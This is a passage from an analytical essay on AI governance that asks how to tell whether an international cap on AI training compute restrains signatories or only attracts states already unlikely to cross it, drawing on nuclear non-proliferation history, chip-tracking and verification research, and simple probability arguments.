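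The first months of an agreement may therefore provide almost no evidence of whether it binds. Suppose a signatory's chance of crossing without the agreement is 2 per cent in the first six months and 40 per cent in the last six months of the second year. A clean record favours "it binds" by 1.02 to 1 in the first period and by 1.67 to 1 in the later one. A review held after a year would mostly cover months in which the signatory was unlikely to cross anyway.

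The temptation to break an agreement could also fall. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a cap on training compute does not stop progress, because better algorithms and data can still improve models. If companies can build what they want while staying under the cap, they have little reason to cross it, and their compliance is little evidence that the agreement restrains them.

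Fast change does give researchers one advantage, because an AI agreement might face several comparable shocks within two or three years, whereas Australia's nuclear policy faced two a decade apart.

### Breaches may be harder to see

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements. It reports that researchers using public sources had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but had located the data centres holding only 15 per cent of the total. Their search covered only large sites, so a determined inspectorate could find more. Satellites reliably find facilities that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. As developers learn to do more with less compute, inspectors will have to look for smaller facilities, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect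 this search to become unworkable before other parts of enforcement do.

Existing controls on chip exports give some idea of the difficulty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

When inspectors can miss a breach, a clean record is worth less:

strength of evidence = 1 ÷ (1 − chance of detection × chance of crossing)

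If only half of all breaches would be detected, a clean record from the signatory with an 80 per cent chance of breaching when unrestrained is evidence of 1.7 to 1 that the agreement restrains, down from 5 to 1 with full detection. Clean records from ten ordinary signatories together provide 1.5 to 1, down from 2.2 to 1.

New chips are easier to track, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the leading ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could follow these from the factory to a monitored site. The main gap would then be chips that a state had hidden before it joined. Those would matter less each year as chips improved, unless the compute needed for a dangerous model fell just as fast.

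### What AI researchers take from the NPT

Many proposals for governing AI borrow from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. These works often discuss how the technologies differ: AI is software, it develops quickly, private companies lead the work, and governments disagree about the danger. Some also admit the limits of reasoning from a single historical case, which has no direct counterfactual and whose record may be biased.

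Hatz does not list the selection of treaty members among the concerns. Some of the 43 works may discuss it, but apparently not prominently enough for it to appear in a review of their limitations. The remark about counterfactuals comes close, but it is a general warning about history and does not explain why a record of high compliance is especially likely to mislead.

One argument in the review concerns a different kind of selection. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues think the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. This helps explain why governments wrote the treaty, much as Downs and colleagues would explain it, but not why the other members complied.

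Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that the strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures and have caught the few serious violations that states are known to have attempted. Baker adds that verification is only one factor in whether an AI treaty is worth pursuing.

Selection affects even this narrower record. The NPT's strongest inspection system includes the Additional Protocol, which states can choose whether to accept. A government planning to cheat has good reason to refuse it, so inspectors with the best tools may have worked mostly in states that had no such plans. The record is also a weak test of inspections if few states tried to cheat. If there were three attempts and inspectors caught all of them, a system with only a half chance of catching each attempt would have the same record one time in eight.

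Comparisons between treaties have the same problem. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) argues that the lack of a formal verification protocol allowed violations of the Biological Weapons Convention, and concludes that AI agreements will need robust verification. That may well be right, but governments may accept inspection most readily when they already intend to comply, so treaties with inspectors could have better records even if the inspectors deterred nobody.

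*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) does draw on the statistical research when it discusses how to attract signatories, citing Hoffman and colleagues' finding that enforcement helps. Selection could also explain that finding.

Two proposals describe who would sign. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) offers a draft for governments that have "recognized the dangers" of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Finke reasons that states willing to negotiate a limit would probably regard AI as comparable in danger to nuclear war. Both assumptions are sensible for designing an agreement, but they also imply that the signatories would have their own reasons to hold back. Their compliance would not by itself show that the agreement restrained them.

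Unlike most of this work, Gan models the decision to join. But the model takes each country's gains and losses as given, so the decision to join reveals nothing new about what either country wants.

### Plans recorded before signing

The most useful record would show what each state and company intended before anyone knew the terms. A contract for enough chips and electricity to support a training run well above the cap could justify a figure like the 80 per cent in the example, but a minister's speech about leading the world in AI could not.

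Nuclear history offers a rough model. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, a magazine essay, quotes a forecast by the American defence secretary Robert McNamara that eight more states might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany joined the NPT in the 1970s and never built a bomb, while the other four built one.

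That is weaker evidence for the treaty than it looks, given the dates and the choices behind them. China had its bomb before the treaty existed, and Israel probably did too. India and South Africa chose to stay outside the treaty while they built theirs. Sweden had decided against a bomb before it signed. The forecast shows that the four members could have built one, which makes their restraint more interesting than that of most members, but it doesn't show that they would have.

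An AI forecast could do better by giving a probability for each state. It would also have to start early. Von Stein advises researchers to look at conduct well before signature as well as after it. Otherwise, compliance that began before signature could hide the agreement's effect. For example, a company that halved its plans during the negotiations would look uninterested to anyone who began keeping records on the day of signing.

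Governments could also exaggerate their plans to win a higher cap or a bigger reward for giving them up, though past spending is harder to fake than stated plans. Even reliable records of plans show only that a signatory gave something up, and finding out why requires other evidence.

### Costs accepted on entry

A state that makes a real sacrifice to join is probably sincere. Simmons and Hopkins add that ratifying a treaty usually takes a government more political effort than announcing a policy, because it must win over people who want it bound as well as those who like the policy. Opponents who expect the treaty to bind will resist harder. A fierce fight over ratification is therefore some evidence that insiders expected the cap to matter, as Australian officials did when they worried about how far they could go under the NPT.

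But strict entry requirements can make later compliance less informative. Suppose inspections cut the share of tempted states that sign from 30 to 10 per cent, as in the top row of the table. The members are then more reliable, so ten clean records favour "it binds" by only 1.3 to 1. A requirement to stop something, such as a training run already under way, is an exception because the state changes its behaviour when it joins, although the government may have wanted to cancel the run anyway.

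Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined a database of 128 arms control agreements to see whether more states sign but fail to ratify when verification is demanding. They found no such increase, and if anything the gap between signatures and ratifications was slightly smaller. They conclude that tougher inspection does not shrink membership, but the data don't quite support that because the gap covers only states that signed. A government put off by inspection may never have signed, or may have had the provision removed during the negotiations.

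### New leaders and advancing rivals

The study of changes of government under Article VIII suggests looking at what happens when the government changes in a country that has joined an AI agreement. The best evidence of restraint would be a party that campaigned against the cap, won office, had the right to withdraw and still kept the country's companies under the cap. It would be hard to explain that compliance by the preferences of the government that signed.

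Such cases will be rare. American policy can change sharply at an election, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that President Biden's successor rescinded his 2023 order on AI. But China has had the same ruling party since 1949. A new government may also change its mind once officials brief it on the dangers, and it would then comply out of conviction.

A rival's advance is a more likely test. Finke imagines a state outside the agreement that was far behind but acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building the facilities. Signatories would then have a strong reason to leave. Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build. If a signatory believed the rival was catching up and still stayed under the cap throughout, that would be better evidence of restraint than several quiet years.

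If a state gave notice, waited four months and then crossed the agreed limit, it would have complied with every rule, and the agreement would have delayed it by perhaps four months. Researchers should decide beforehand how to count such a case, or they will argue about it as they still do about North Korea.

The end of an agreement could also provide evidence of restraint. Finke warns that developers who expect a cap to expire might use the remaining time to prepare. That would weaken the agreement, but a rush of chip orders and construction just before the expiry date would suggest that the cap had been holding them back.

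### Inspection data

Inspectors could record the size of each declared training run. If many runs fell just below the cap, and runs had not clustered there before the agreement, the cap probably made some of them smaller. Economists look for similar clusters at tax thresholds. If the largest run used a tenth of the permitted compute, the cap probably wasn't restraining anyone.

A cluster would be evidence of constraint even if the agreement did little for safety. It wouldn't prove that the models were less capable, because a developer could split one large run into several smaller ones or use better algorithms to get the same result from less compute.

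Undeclared work is a separate problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check compliance. Three are technical: security features in the chips, taps on the connections between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The last three are the closest to being ready, while much of the technology still has to be built or tested against a determined cheat.

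Early evidence about hidden training would therefore come mostly from people, and nobody knows how often they would report it. Baker and colleagues recommend exercises in which testers try to defeat the technical systems. If the testers evaded detection half the time, the chance of detection in the formula above would be about 50 per cent. Real cheats might do better or worse than the testers, but using a measured rate is better than assuming that inspectors see everything.

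### The case for an agreement that only screens

Even if all these tests suggest that an agreement restrains nobody, some would still want it because it separates states that are more likely to cross from those that are less likely to. In the example, every state initially has a 20 per cent chance of crossing. Once the agreement opens, the chance is 7.7 per cent for a signatory and 64 per cent for a state that stays out, since 14 of the 22 non-signatories would cross. Intelligence agencies could watch those 22 states instead of all 100 and still cover 70 per cent of the states likely to cross.

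Other governments could then act on the information. Koopmanschap and Barten consider, among other measures, a presumption against transferring chips to anyone outside the controls. If that stopped some non-signatories from crossing, the agreement would reduce the number of crossings without changing what any signatory did. Von Stein similarly rejects the bleak view that, because Article VIII mainly screens states, the IMF does little. Entry requirements that keep out unwilling states let markets know whom to trust. However, knowing who has joined an arms agreement can alarm neighbours as well as reassure them.

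The argument is weaker for AI than it looks from the numbers. Six of the 20 states that would cross are inside the agreement, and other states may be less suspicious of them because they are members. More importantly, the United States and China already watch each other closely. If one of them refused to sign, the other would learn something about its intentions but might have no safe way to stop it. The draft agreement on superintelligence aims to prevent anyone from building it, and identifying likely builders achieves that only if somebody can act on the information.

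A better argument for starting with an agreement that screens is that governments could tighten it later. Baker points out that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all followed weaker ones, and recommends building a limited system for AI that governments can expand quickly when they want to. A cap too high to restrain anyone could still establish the declarations, the inspectors and the habit of letting them in. If governments then lowered the cap, some members would probably object or leave. Any that stayed and cancelled work they had already planned would provide the first good evidence that the agreement could restrain a state.
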